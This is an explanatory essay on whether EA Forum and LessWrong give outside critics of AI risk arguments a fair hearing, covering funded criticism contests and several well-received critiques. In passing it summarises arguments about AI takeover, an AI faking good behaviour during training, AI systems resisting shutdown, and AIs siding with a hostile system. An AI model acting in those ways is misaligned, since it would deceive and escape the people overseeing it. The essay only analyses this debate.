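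People who think AI may kill everyone have strong reason to spend years on the subject, raise money and prepare answers to common objections, while those who think it won't can worry about climate change, pandemics or poverty instead. One sceptic estimated that AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff, while almost no organisations existed to argue the other side. The sceptic had earned nothing from numerous articles and didn't think writing them had been rational.

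If people who find an argument convincing are more motivated to write about it, the published opinions can be heavily skewed even when moderators and voters filter nothing out. Suppose 1,000 academics hear an AI risk argument and 100 find it convincing. If 20% of the convinced and 1% of the unconvinced write about it, readers will see 20 pieces in favour and 9 against. More than two-thirds of the writing will support a view that only a tenth of the academics hold.

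The nine critics won't be typical of the 900 either. The sceptic thinks that people who bother to write usually have some further motive, such as anger at the movement, political loyalty or the fun of mocking strange beliefs, and that this shows in their work. Forum members may then form a low opinion of outside critics because the calmer ones didn't write.

One reader disagreed in part, arguing that careful writers on AI risk wouldn't turn to writing hit pieces if nobody paid them, and that many of the early ones gave up income and reputation to write. Another answered that motivation is necessary for good criticism but doesn't guarantee it. Climate change is a harder case for the theory, because people who deny it should ignore the issue, yet they have run a well-funded campaign. The sceptic explains this by saying that climate policy threatens powerful industries, and that AI companies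 might pay for criticism of AI risk arguments if regulation began to hurt them.

A difference in motivation doesn't show which side is right. The scientists who correctly warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than the people who were unconcerned.

Forum members can widen the gap by what they choose to answer. The sceptic compared the responses to two critics' work. A hostile magazine article about effective altruism drew mass discussion and replies from well-known figures, though the sceptic thought the article was bad. A careful academic paper by the philosopher David Thorstad against the idea of an intelligence explosion got modest upvotes and a few comments. Another reader saw the same pattern with Gebru. She writes rigorous papers on her own research, but the reader thought people dismissed all her work because of her angrier remarks and never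 seriously rebutted the papers.

The most practical remedy is to pay people to study AI risk whatever they already think about it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, who examined the question in depth and debated it with people who were worried. The superforecasters' final estimates of the danger were much lower than those of effective altruists. Their estimates may be wrong, but they had not sought out the subject because it frightened or annoyed them.

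### Critics who depend on the same funders

Some critics already work in the field and fear for their funding. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had ties to university institutes that study existential risk when they released their paper *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They argued that a narrow set of values, including longtermism and faith in technology, had shaped the study of human extinction, and they called for more diverse and democratic ways of deciding which risks to accept.

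In an EA Forum post accompanying their paper, Cremer and Kemp said that some people, often senior scholars in the field, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They did not know whether this fear was justified. They described losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, but also thanked other effective altruists who had read drafts and improved the arguments. Forum members upvoted the post heavily and discussed it at length. Some were grateful that they had spoken up, while others thought the paper was poorly argued.

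Cremer and Kemp described pressure from colleagues who read their drafts before publication. The forum itself did not suppress their criticism. A colleague who advises against publication may want to protect a grant or may think the paper is bad, and people who never saw the drafts can't tell which. Cremer and Kemp published anyway, but if a junior researcher had followed the same advice, the criticism would never have appeared on the forum.

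## What the criticism contests show

Six months after Cremer and Kemp published their paper, people in effective altruism began offering money for criticism. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) launched the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes for critical writing about the movement's ideas, organisations and projects. Red teaming means making the strongest reasonable case against a plan or belief, whatever you think of it. The money came from a grant programme of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

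The contest was partly an attempt to reach the critics the forums were missing. Its organisers thought that people in effective altruism heard too much from one another, and they hoped the prizes would bring in outside experts.

### How the 2022 contest worked

Anyone could enter, with or without a connection to effective altruism, and entrants could stay anonymous. They could tag a post on the EA Forum or send their work through an online form. An academic could use the form to submit a paper without earning karma, facing a vote or answering comments. Anyone who nominated a stranger's work would get 5% of whatever it won, and the organisers offered to consider paying in advance for large projects.

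At least two judges read every entry, and no judge could veto a winner. The main test was how far an entry had changed a judge's mind about something important. Vaintrob and colleagues also wanted entries to be critical, important, constructive, open about their evidence, aware of existing replies, novel and focused, though an entry did not need all seven qualities. They were prepared to pay another $100,000 for work that seemed likely to change the movement's course, but nobody won it.

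Most of the 13 original judges belonged to the movement, including staff of CEA and of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large funder of effective altruist causes. The panel also included an independent blogger. Judges could step aside if an entry criticised their employer, and several did.

### Who won

The contest received 341 entries, 105 of them through the form. The judges disqualified about 45, mostly for being too old, and awarded $120,000 to 31 of the remaining entries. Three authors won the top prizes, which totaled $65,000. Seven entries won $5,000 each, and twenty won $1,000 each.

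Five of the 31 winning entries appear to have come from outsiders. Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider, wrote two. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, and Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher, wrote one each, and the academics Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer wrote one together. Only one winning entry, by Jennifer Lin, directly disputed an argument for AI risk.

| | Disputes an AI risk argument | Other subjects |
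|---|---|---|
| Author apparently an outsider | 0 | 5 |
| Author an insider, or unclear | 1 | 25 |

The rows are less certain than the columns, because several winners were anonymous and others were partly involved in the movement. Lin is hard to classify because she called her work an external review but also planned to publish it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Lin won $20,000 for examining a report by Ajeya Cotra that many people in effective altruism relied on to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such a system with biological quantities, including all the computation that evolution performed in producing the human brain. The argument is that if evolution found intelligence with that much computation, developers with as much should be able to as well. Lin replied that this sets an upper limit on the computation needed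 only if someone can describe a space of possible algorithms that contains a suitable one and that a computer can search efficiently. Nobody knew how to describe such a space. She also gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence.

The judges thought these objections were central, but complained that Lin did little to help people who had to make decisions in the meantime. The objections had a small but definite effect on one judge, who became less convinced that the evolutionary comparison could predict transformative AI by 2100.

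A few other winners wrote on nearby subjects. Haydn Belfield warned that well-meaning people could talk themselves into a race to build AI. His warning assumes that the danger is real. Pettigrew and David Thorstad questioned the reasoning for placing such a high value on preventing extinction. Their arguments bear on the fifth premise of the AI risk argument, about priorities, but apply equally to other extinction risks, such as asteroids.

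Critics of the AI risk arguments did enter. James Fodor criticized well-known AI takeover scenarios, and one judge praised his entry and shared his doubts, but it won nothing. The EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page also lists a post arguing that "slow takeover" scenarios would collapse into a fight among many AI systems, which did not win either. Since 310 entries won nothing, we can infer little about bias from these two losses.

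### What one judge learned from 170 entries

Gavin Leech, an AI researcher on the panel, read 170 entries, half the total. He thought the contest was great overall and had produced dozens of new points, but that most entrants made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. He suggested that effective altruists may not respond to criticism, that critics may not read earlier critics, or that a few objections may occur to everyone. He and others planned a public tracker of criticisms to find out which explanation was right.

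He also complained that academics were "stuck in 2015". Almost all the academic papers he saw dealt with effective altruism before it turned towards the long-term future, and some responded only to a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Singer. He named one exception, but he removed the examples of what he was criticising because they seemed mean, so readers cannot judge how fair he was.

If Leech was right, his complaint helps explain the empty cell in the table, since an academic who was still answering Singer's case for giving to the poor had no reason to mention AI. But an objection can be correct even if its target is old. For example, the objection that effective altruists trust rough numbers too much can be made against a malaria charity or an AI forecast. Leech came close to conceding this when he wrote that the fairest criticism he heard from outside the movement was an old one, that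 effective altruists act as if choosing between causes were far less uncertain than it is.

### Improvements and fundamental objections

Bob Jacobs, who used to be closely involved in effective altruism, objected that the contest's rules and choice of winners favoured improvements to the movement over fundamental criticism of it. He argued that the prizes look like strong evidence that the movement rewards critics only if you ignore who won and who lost. Vandaele (2025) shared Jacobs's essay on the EA Forum in *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*.

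A commenter in the *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* discussion read the summaries of the 31 contest winners and judged that a sceptical outsider would recognise only four as criticism of effective altruism. The commenter did not assess the quality of the other 27, which included Bates's entries. Those entries rebuilt a spreadsheet that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities, and showed how to handle its uncertainty better.

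The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar objection while the contest was still open. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* he praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but argued that they welcomed it only within a framework they took for granted. He listed 21 assumptions behind the announcement. He entered the essay in the contest and won $1,000, although many of the judges disagreed with it. Leech, who also disagreed, found only two errors in the list.

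The rules partly support Mowshowitz. For importance, the organisers asked for issues that affect the movement's ability to do the most good, and they preferred entries that recommended a specific, realistic action. Someone who thinks the movement should disband has trouble meeting either request. One forum member asked whether such an entry could win, arguing that a good case for giving up a failing project saves everyone a lot of time. The member could not imagine a society of logical positivists in 1951 giving W. V. O. Quine a prize for "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", which did so much damage to their philosophy.

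In the organisers' defence, none of the criteria was compulsory, they welcomed broad criticism, and they gave prizes to some entries that had a few strong supporters on the panel but no consensus. One judge suspected that entries that attacked the movement's foundations more made fewer clear recommendations, because each task takes a lot of work. Leech thought that really fundamental criticism changes people over about three years, and that they don't remember where it came from, so a panel voting within a month would miss it. He also blamed the weakness of the judges, but to a lesser extent.

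Lukas Gloor's entry is the best counterexample to Jacobs's claim. Gloor won $20,000 for arguing that a decent person need not accept any single theory of how good it is to create new people. One judge read the entry as showing that we have no duty to bring happy future people into existence. Many longtermists rely on the value of those future lives when they argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else, so the entry challenged the movement's foundations even though it was written as a contribution to ethics. Jacobs was right about most of the winners, but fundamental criticism could win if it came in a form the judges respected.

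Several commenters on Jacobs's essay were less patient. One asked what was new in it, and another objected to people reposting ideas that hundreds of comments had already addressed. A third replied that the earlier discussions had been inconclusive and that many members had joined since. Jacobs was mostly writing about power and money in the movement, so these replies don't show whether he was right about the contest.

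### The Future Fund's AI prizes

In September 2022 the Future Fund announced a contest about AI itself. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, published the fund's own probabilities and offered money to anyone who could change them. They wrote that all their work on AI might be "a misguided sideshow", and that if so they wanted to know before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to test a common claim, that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI but couldn't be bothered. These were the main prizes:

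| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for lowering it to | $500,000 for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will destroy humanity or most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Moving either of the first two estimates to below 3% or above 75% would have earned $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it moved no estimate that far.

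To reach these thresholds, sceptics had to shift the odds less than pessimists did. Lowering the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% (odds of 1:4) to 10% (1:9) meant shifting the odds by a factor of 2.25, while raising it to 45% meant a factor of about 3.3. For the larger prize on catastrophe, sceptics had to shift the odds by a factor of about 6 and pessimists by a factor of 17.

A sceptic still had a lot to prove. Klee had written an argument against AGI by 2043, and a reader on Klee's blog worked out what it would take to bring a 20% estimate below 2%. A sceptic relying on one obstacle would have to be about 95% sure that it was real, and the obstacle would have to make AGI by 2043 about 95% less likely. Klee agreed with the arithmetic but pointed out that it assumes the fund had no other reason to doubt its estimate.

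Many academics could have entered to win half a million dollars, but they could win only if the fund read their entries. Beckstead and colleagues did not promise to read every entry. They expected a winning argument to attract a lot of positive attention or be recommended by people they trusted. A panel of superforecasters was to check their decisions, but only on entries that forum members had upvoted or someone had nominated. A critic could therefore have lost because voters ignored the entry, so the contest might have reproduced any bias the forums had.

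FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing for himself, thought it very unlikely that anyone would be paid. The contest that had offered the most money for criticism of AI risk arguments therefore provides no evidence about whether AI safety forums filter out outside critics.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Beckstead suggested that disappointed entrants try Open Philanthropy, which took up the idea with much less money. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for new considerations about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They paid fixed sums to six entries instead of rewarding changes of a certain size. The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the winners:

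| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | An AI is less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour in training by default |
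| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable classes of past events can supply a starting estimate of the chance of AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should allow for uncertainty about each of their inputs |

Bates's argument depends on the fact that an average risk can be much higher than the risk in most of the possible cases. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each is either 10% or 90% likely, but you have no idea which. There are four equally likely cases, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The average is 25%, yet in three of the four cases the risk is below 10%. A forecaster who reports only the average hides the fact that we probably live in one of the safer worlds. However, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may still reasonably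 use the 25%.

These results are much better evidence of openness than those of the 2022 contest, because an organisation that spent heavily on AI risk gave prizes to six entries that were, taken together, more sceptical than it was. If its judges had rewarded only agreement with their own views, they would have chosen very different winners.

But some of the winners already knew the community. Pope was a well-known dissenter on LessWrong, and several others wrote about problems that only people who follow AI safety closely would recognise. Bates is the clearest case of an outsider who did well. Before entering the 2022 contest, he asked a question on the EA Forum to make sure he was criticising the best work available, which the judges called a brilliant example to follow. He won $25,000 for work on charities and another $25,000 the next year for disputing AI forecasts. He succeeded partly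 by learning what forum members already believed, and few outsiders will do that for an uncertain prize.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its study of superforecasters, who had remained much less worried about AI than effective altruists were. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The institute had not entered the contest, but its study impressed Open Philanthropy more than any of the 135 competing essays. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

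A reader of the EA Forum copy of the announcement asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy had become. Schukraft replied that its staff held many different views, and that even the judges had not moved "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, who had asked for the best challenges to their own opinions. He gave no figures. The judges may have found the arguments weak, already known and allowed for most of them, or been stubborn. Individual estimates from before and after the reading would have helped to distinguish these explanations, and the Future Fund's design, despite its faults, would have produced similar data.

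In the thread *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022), Cohen proposed that anonymous reviewers send their comments to the authors and revise them after reading the authors' replies. Academics would have recognised this procedure, and it would have let an outside critic correct a judge who had misunderstood an unfamiliar argument.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable contest in 2025 or 2026. A forum member who had found the prizes an effective way to get useful criticism asked in *Prizes for EA Red Teaming* whether they would come back. The contests ran over about 18 months in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of how willing funders are to pay for criticism now.

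### Paid and unpaid critics

The contests show that some influential people in effective altruism were willing to pay for criticism, including criticism of their reasons for worrying about AI. They don't show how forum members treat critics outside a contest. In 2022, two judges had to read each entry, whereas a forum reader can downvote a post after one paragraph. The judges also knew they were meant to look for good criticism.

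The prizes also did little to overcome sceptics' reluctance to write long critiques. Entries earned an average of about $350 in 2022, which is poor pay for a careful paper, and about $1,700 in 2023. Effective altruism's loudest online critics stayed away from the 2022 contest. This didn't surprise one judge, who reasoned that people who want the movement to disappear have no reason to help improve it.

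The organisers also decided what counted as useful. Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, and thought they might choose different winners. It would take less work to give both panels the same 50 entries and publish the two rankings. Where the panels agreed, it would be hard to blame the result on the judges' loyalties.

One entry that won no prize shows why the choice of judges matters. It argued that relying on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave the movement a conflict of interest, and it criticised the friendly coverage he had received. A judge later said it was worth reading, though he didn't agree with all of it. FTX, whose money had funded the contest, collapsed the following month. The judge later pointed out that professional investors had also missed the problem, and that hindsight makes it look obvious. He thought that members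 had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried, but that the movement had no reliable way to act on them.

Data from the 2022 contest could be used to study how ordinary forum readers respond to criticism. About 236 of the entries were posted on the EA Forum, where members voted on them, and the judges scored them separately. If critical posts that the judges rated highly often had low karma (the forum's vote score), voters were probably missing or punishing good criticism. The judges were insiders with their own tastes, so agreement between them and the voters would be weaker evidence that voters judged criticism fairly. The organisers have the judges' scores but have not published them.

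## Critical posts that were well received

Some critics have been well received on the forums even when no prize was offered for criticism. The best-known examples range from a charity evaluator's criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012 to an AI company's criticism of Yudkowsky in 2025. People who defend the forums often cite such posts, so it matters who wrote them, what they disputed and whether anyone changed a claim in response.

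### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute, now called MIRI, to donors (Karnofsky, 2012). People had kept asking GiveWell to assess it. Karnofsky posted the piece only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

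The Institute wanted a theory that would let someone build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fitted reasonably well with what humans want. Karnofsky was more pessimistic about this plan than the people he was criticising. Even if the Institute produced such a theory and 100 brilliant and experienced people checked the proof, he put the chance of catastrophe from switching the system on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

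Karnofsky also thought they had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected general AI could too. This is an objection to the third premise of the AI risk argument, since a program that only displays answers has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown.

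Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything the Institute had published. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* entry, the post became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong, though later posts have scored higher. Institute staff posted two replies, and another member opened a separate discussion of each objection. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that he valued Karnofsky's work and appreciated the clarity and substance of the objections.

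Readers were just as warm in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where one said that the Institute desperately needed to hire someone like the critic who wrote it. They were less receptive to its idea of tool AI. Yudkowsky answered that a mistake in a very advanced AI would be about as deadly whether its designers called it a tool or an agent, because getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool. Another reader pointed out that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it could accidentally give an AI control of the world. A systems administrator said that tools turn into agents in his ordinary work, because once a program answers a question reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Developers have since done much the same with language models, so on this point the commenters predicted better than the critic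 did.

The post's effect on the Institute is less clear. Muehlhauser listed many improvements in how it was run, but some of them dated from before he joined in September 2011. Karnofsky himself had noticed that the new leadership was trying to fix the Institute's problems. The theoretical dispute stayed open. Nine and a half years later, a LessWrong reader noticed that some of the same objections had come up again in Yudkowsky's recent debates with other researchers.

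Karnofsky was also less of an outsider than his post suggests. In a blog post two years earlier, GiveWell (2010) had accepted that there were "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, though it doubted that the Institute was a good place to give money. In 2012 he still considered reducing existential risk a promising area for donors, and he later ran Open Philanthropy. His influence over where donors gave would have earned him a reply even if the post had been mediocre.

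Some commenters doubted that the score showed open-mindedness. One suspected that most readers had upvoted a good summary of doubts they already held, and had not been persuaded of anything. Another, who often criticised the site, complained that readers treated mildly worded criticism as minor and downvoted strongly worded criticism for its tone. If the first commenter was right, the votes reflected how many members privately doubted the Institute, which would also be a healthy sign, though not of open-mindedness.

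### Two computer scientists from Harvard

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor of theoretical computer science, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, are the clearest outsiders among the well-received critics. In November 2022 they published "AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing '3-dimensional chess'" on LessWrong and on Barak's academic blog.

Barak and Edelman doubted that an AI with long-term goals could outmanoeuvre people who had other AI systems doing short tasks for them. They argued that extra intelligence only slightly improves long-term plans because the world is so chaotic, and that successful leaders are not usually the cleverest people. AI would help much more with tasks such as writing code or finding a flaw in a design, and people could use it for those while deciding strategy themselves. On this view, a hostile AI might want to resist shutdown,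 as the third premise says, but it would probably lose.

The obvious objection is that people may hand strategy over to AI as well, either because AI becomes better at it or because it is faster and cheaper. The argument also assumes that the short-task systems would not side with a hostile system that offered them a deal. Readers received the post well, and Barak answered objections in the comments. He later joined OpenAI and worked on safety there. It is hard to identify a forecast or model that anyone revised because of his and Edelman's post.

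These critics stated the hypothesis they were attacking, set out the claims it depended on, and said which ones they rejected. Good academic blogs already do this, so the critics did not have to imitate LessWrong's style to be heard. A conference paper or a historical critique would have needed more adaptation.

### Pope, Belrose and the optimists

Quintin Pope was already well known on LessWrong when he published "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" in March 2023, a response to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless*. He later won one of Open Philanthropy's two largest prizes. Pope described himself as an alignment insider who put the chance of doom at about 5%. He thought outsiders tend to attack a strange belief in general terms because they never learn the insiders' language, so he responded to Yudkowsky's specific arguments.

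One of the arguments Pope answered, which Turner also disputes, compares evolution to the training of an AI. Pope replied that evolution did not train our values directly but shaped a brain that learns, and that people pick up most of their values during their own lives. He argued that AI training should be compared to this learning, and that this learning produces much more predictable results. If he is right, the second premise of the AI risk argument loses one of its main supports.

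Forum members upvoted Pope's post heavily. Yudkowsky commented that it was rather long, asked Pope to give his strongest point as a sample, and wondered why Pope had answered a simplified interview instead of more detailed writings. These are reasonable comments from a busy person, but a critic who keeps an objection short to get it read can seem ignorant of the literature, and may go unread if it is thorough.

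In November 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, published "AI is easy to control" on their own website. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They expected developers to influence AI considerably better than parents and employers influence people, whose heads they cannot look inside, because developers can inspect and adjust every number in a neural network and run it through the same situation as often as they like.

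In a detailed reply on LessWrong, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes said he would still be pessimistic about AI takeover even if control had an easy technical solution, because someone would have to apply it everywhere it was needed. He also asked whether people could agree in advance to set the essay aside if developers trained future AI very differently from present language models. This second point is central to the dispute because Belrose and Pope were reasoning from existing systems, while Byrnes was mainly worried about a kind that does not exist yet.

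In one LessWrong thread, Belrose offered to hold a dialogue with Nate Soares of MIRI and promised more critiques from what she called the Optimist community. A member thanked her and Pope for their careful counterarguments, and said that some of these had led people the member knew to rethink their positions and shift a little. This is secondhand evidence of changed minds, but few critics get even that much. The same member spent much longer asking her not to divide people into tribes of optimists and pessimists. Someone else called this playing dumb, saying that the rationalist and effective altruist communities were plainly pessimistic. Much of the later discussion was about what the two words mean.

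### titotal and the AI 2027 models

The best example of a critic changing something is a more technical post, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", published in June 2025. Its author, titotal, is a pseudonymous physicist who had argued against AI risk on the EA Forum for years. The post criticizes the forecasting model behind the AI 2027 scenario, and therefore the date in the first premise.

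One part of that model extrapolated the length of task that AI systems can complete. In one version of the curve, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite amount of time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

titotal pointed out that the starting point then hardly matters. The following figures are an illustration, not the model's own output. They compare an AI that needs ten doublings to reach some target with one that is about 1,000 times worse and needs twenty:

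| | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings | 45 months | 29 months |
| Twenty doublings | 90 months | 40 months |

With steady doublings, starting 1,000 times further back adds almost four years to the forecast, compared with less than one year on the accelerating curve. A forecaster who chooses the accelerating curve has therefore mostly determined the forecast before considering how good present systems are. titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show the curve their code used.

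Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied in the comments for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He agreed that titotal had found several mistakes and some poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty in thanks. But he did not accept the conclusion. He still considered it a serious possibility that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2027, and he challenged others to build a better model. He first wrote that he did not expect the criticism to shift the forecasters' median date by much, then edited his comment to say that it plausibly would.

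In December 2025 the forecasters' group released a new model with later dates, partly because of titotal's critique. Readers had given the critique a high score, and the forecasters had publicly admitted the errors it identified within days, when a journal would have taken months to do the same.

### An essay that other people posted

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that is trying to automate software engineering and hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. They published the essay on the company's website on 25 November 2025.

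Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables where it needs evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to look friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument would apply to a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may be sinister, but nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. They also reject the claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a powerful AI. They argue that developers can correct mistakes during a long middle stage, when systems are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over.

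Vasco Grilo, a member who liked the essay, copied it to the EA Forum two months later, on 27 January 2026, after Yarrow Bouchard encouraged him to. By 30 September 2026 the copy had a score of 108, which is a good result for an essay that calls the leading case for AI doom closer to theology than to science.

The discussion of Barnett and colleagues was less impressive than the score. Nick Laing found their arguments reasonable but said he had trouble reading them in good faith because their business depended on speeding up AI. Bouchard answered that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, so they were open to the same charge. Members then argued at length about whether these salaries were high, and a comment on salaries in the AI industry scored 37. Yudkowsky's comment explaining a separate gift of cryptocurrency, partly meant to leave him free to change his mind, scored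 33. Eight days after the essay appeared, Bouchard regretted that only one comment had dealt with its substance.

Barnett also joined the thread, but he too wrote about motives. He said he had formed his views before he stood to profit from them, and had expressed doubts about AI risk arguments in hundreds of comments, posts and conversations since at least 2023. Readers gave this a score of 19. The essay's lead author and its main target both took part in the thread, but neither discussed whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

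Later commenters on the EA Forum gave better replies. Barnett and colleagues had argued, much as Pope did, that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training because natural selection acts only on the genome, while training adjusts every parameter in a network. One member replied that developers write a simple scoring rule and a simple procedure for updating the network, rather than choosing each parameter themselves. Both would easily fit into DNA, the member argued, so developers have little more fine control than evolution had. Another objection was that a logical argument about systems far more capable than today's can be sound even if no current system shows the behaviour it predicts.

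A moderator eventually asked people to spend more time on the arguments. The moderator also told one defender of Yudkowsky and Soares that two of his comments were insulting enough to break the forum's norms. By then, the defender had decided that the forum was becoming no better than any other place where confused people talk about AI, and was broadly not worth his time. In this thread, at least, the moderator rebuked someone on the side that critics say the forums protect.

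The essay got a rougher reception on LessWrong. One member recommended it as a high-quality critique that nobody seemed to have shared there. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, posted a copy with rebuttals inserted between the paragraphs, the first before the end of the introduction. Some of the rebuttals address the argument directly. For example, where the founders observe that people rarely catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, S.K. replies that no present model could survive on its own or take over, so none has much to gain by trying. But the rebuttals interrupt the critics' case every few paragraphs, so readers of that copy cannot follow it uninterrupted for long.

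LessWrong members had already debated the essay's charge of unfalsifiability when Barnett made it against MIRI in a comment. One member replied that the charge applies equally to optimists. If a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to grow more capable and more independent, and differ only about what happens once it is strong enough to take over, today's evidence cannot refute either of them. Another member disagreed, arguing that a theory that allows the sky to be either green or not green rules out nothing, whichever rival theory it is compared with. These replies addressed the accusation more closely than most of the later thread on the EA Forum did.

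### What crossposting does for a critic

When someone else posts an author's text on a forum, the author does not need an account or karma and does not have to pass a first-post review. An outside critic who would never join LessWrong could still be read there. The poster's standing also helps, since readers know that another member thought the piece was worth reading.

When someone else posts a critic's text, that person, not the critic, decides when it appears and whether to add rebuttals. If the critic never joins the discussion, members can misread a claim and nobody there has the authority to correct them. Belrose and Barnett both took part, but they already knew the forums well.

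A further limit is that members mostly share writing they have already come across, which comes from people near them. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu publicly offered a bet to people with short AGI timelines, and a LessWrong member later cited their offer as a popular post arguing against AI risk concerns. Another commenter said that effective altruism's own talent pipeline had "incubated" Mechanize's founders. When a LessWrong member shared a magazine essay criticising the campaign against AI risk and praised it as an outsider's account, someone pointed out that its author had been around the wider rationalist community for some time.

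### Which criticisms did well

The table sorts the six critiques by who wrote them, how, and what they were trying to do:

| Critique | Author's standing | Style | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Close outsider who accepted the danger | Long forum post | Reject one organisation's case and plan |
| Barak and Edelman | Outsiders | Academic blog post | Reject the takeover scenario |
| Pope | Insider | Point-by-point forum post | Refute one person's arguments |
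| Belrose and Pope | Insiders | Essay for the public | Reject the claim that control is hard |
| titotal | Established sceptic | Technical review | Correct a forecasting model |
| Barnett and colleagues | Former insiders who run an AI company | Polemical essay | Reject a whole way of arguing |

Only Barak and Edelman are clearly outside critics, and even they work in a neighbouring field and wrote a blog post. None of the six pieces is an academic paper or comes from AI ethics. The writers all argued about whether AI will take over, when it might, or what would prevent it. None of them succeeded by arguing that worrying about takeover distracts from existing harms.

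Nearly all of these critics knew the particular argument they were attacking in detail, most of them from years of reading the forums or talking to forum members. Politeness does not explain why their posts were well received, because their tone varied. Karnofsky was courteous, but titotal put the word "bad" in the title and Barnett and colleagues compared their opponents to theologians.

The critics who got the most concessions made claims that somebody could check. Muehlhauser could see that the Institute had been badly run, and Lifland could look at the code. Both admitted the faults but kept their main conclusions. The broader critiques got votes and long replies, and perhaps moved a few readers, but no leading believer said in response that the danger was much smaller than they had thought.

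Forum members may be judging criticism correctly, accepting good points and rejecting the broad objections because they are mistaken. Or they may be willing to concede a detail but not a premise they have built a career on. The record is consistent with both explanations. A broad objection depends on forecasts that nobody can verify yet, so even a perfectly fair reader would have less reason to concede than Lifland did when he saw an error in his own model.

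### Why a list of successes gives no rate

These cases refute the accusation that the forums bar disagreement as such. Moderators left the posts up, and members gave several of them very high scores and argued with them for days. Two of the targets publicly admitted mistakes.

These six critiques are not enough to estimate how often good criticism succeeds, because the list omits any that moderators rejected, that received few votes, or that critics decided not to write. If these six were the only critiques that ever did well, the success rate would be 60% if critics had submitted ten of equal quality, but 3% if they had submitted 200. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Even a 3% rate would indicate a filter only if equally good posts defending AI risk arguments did better.

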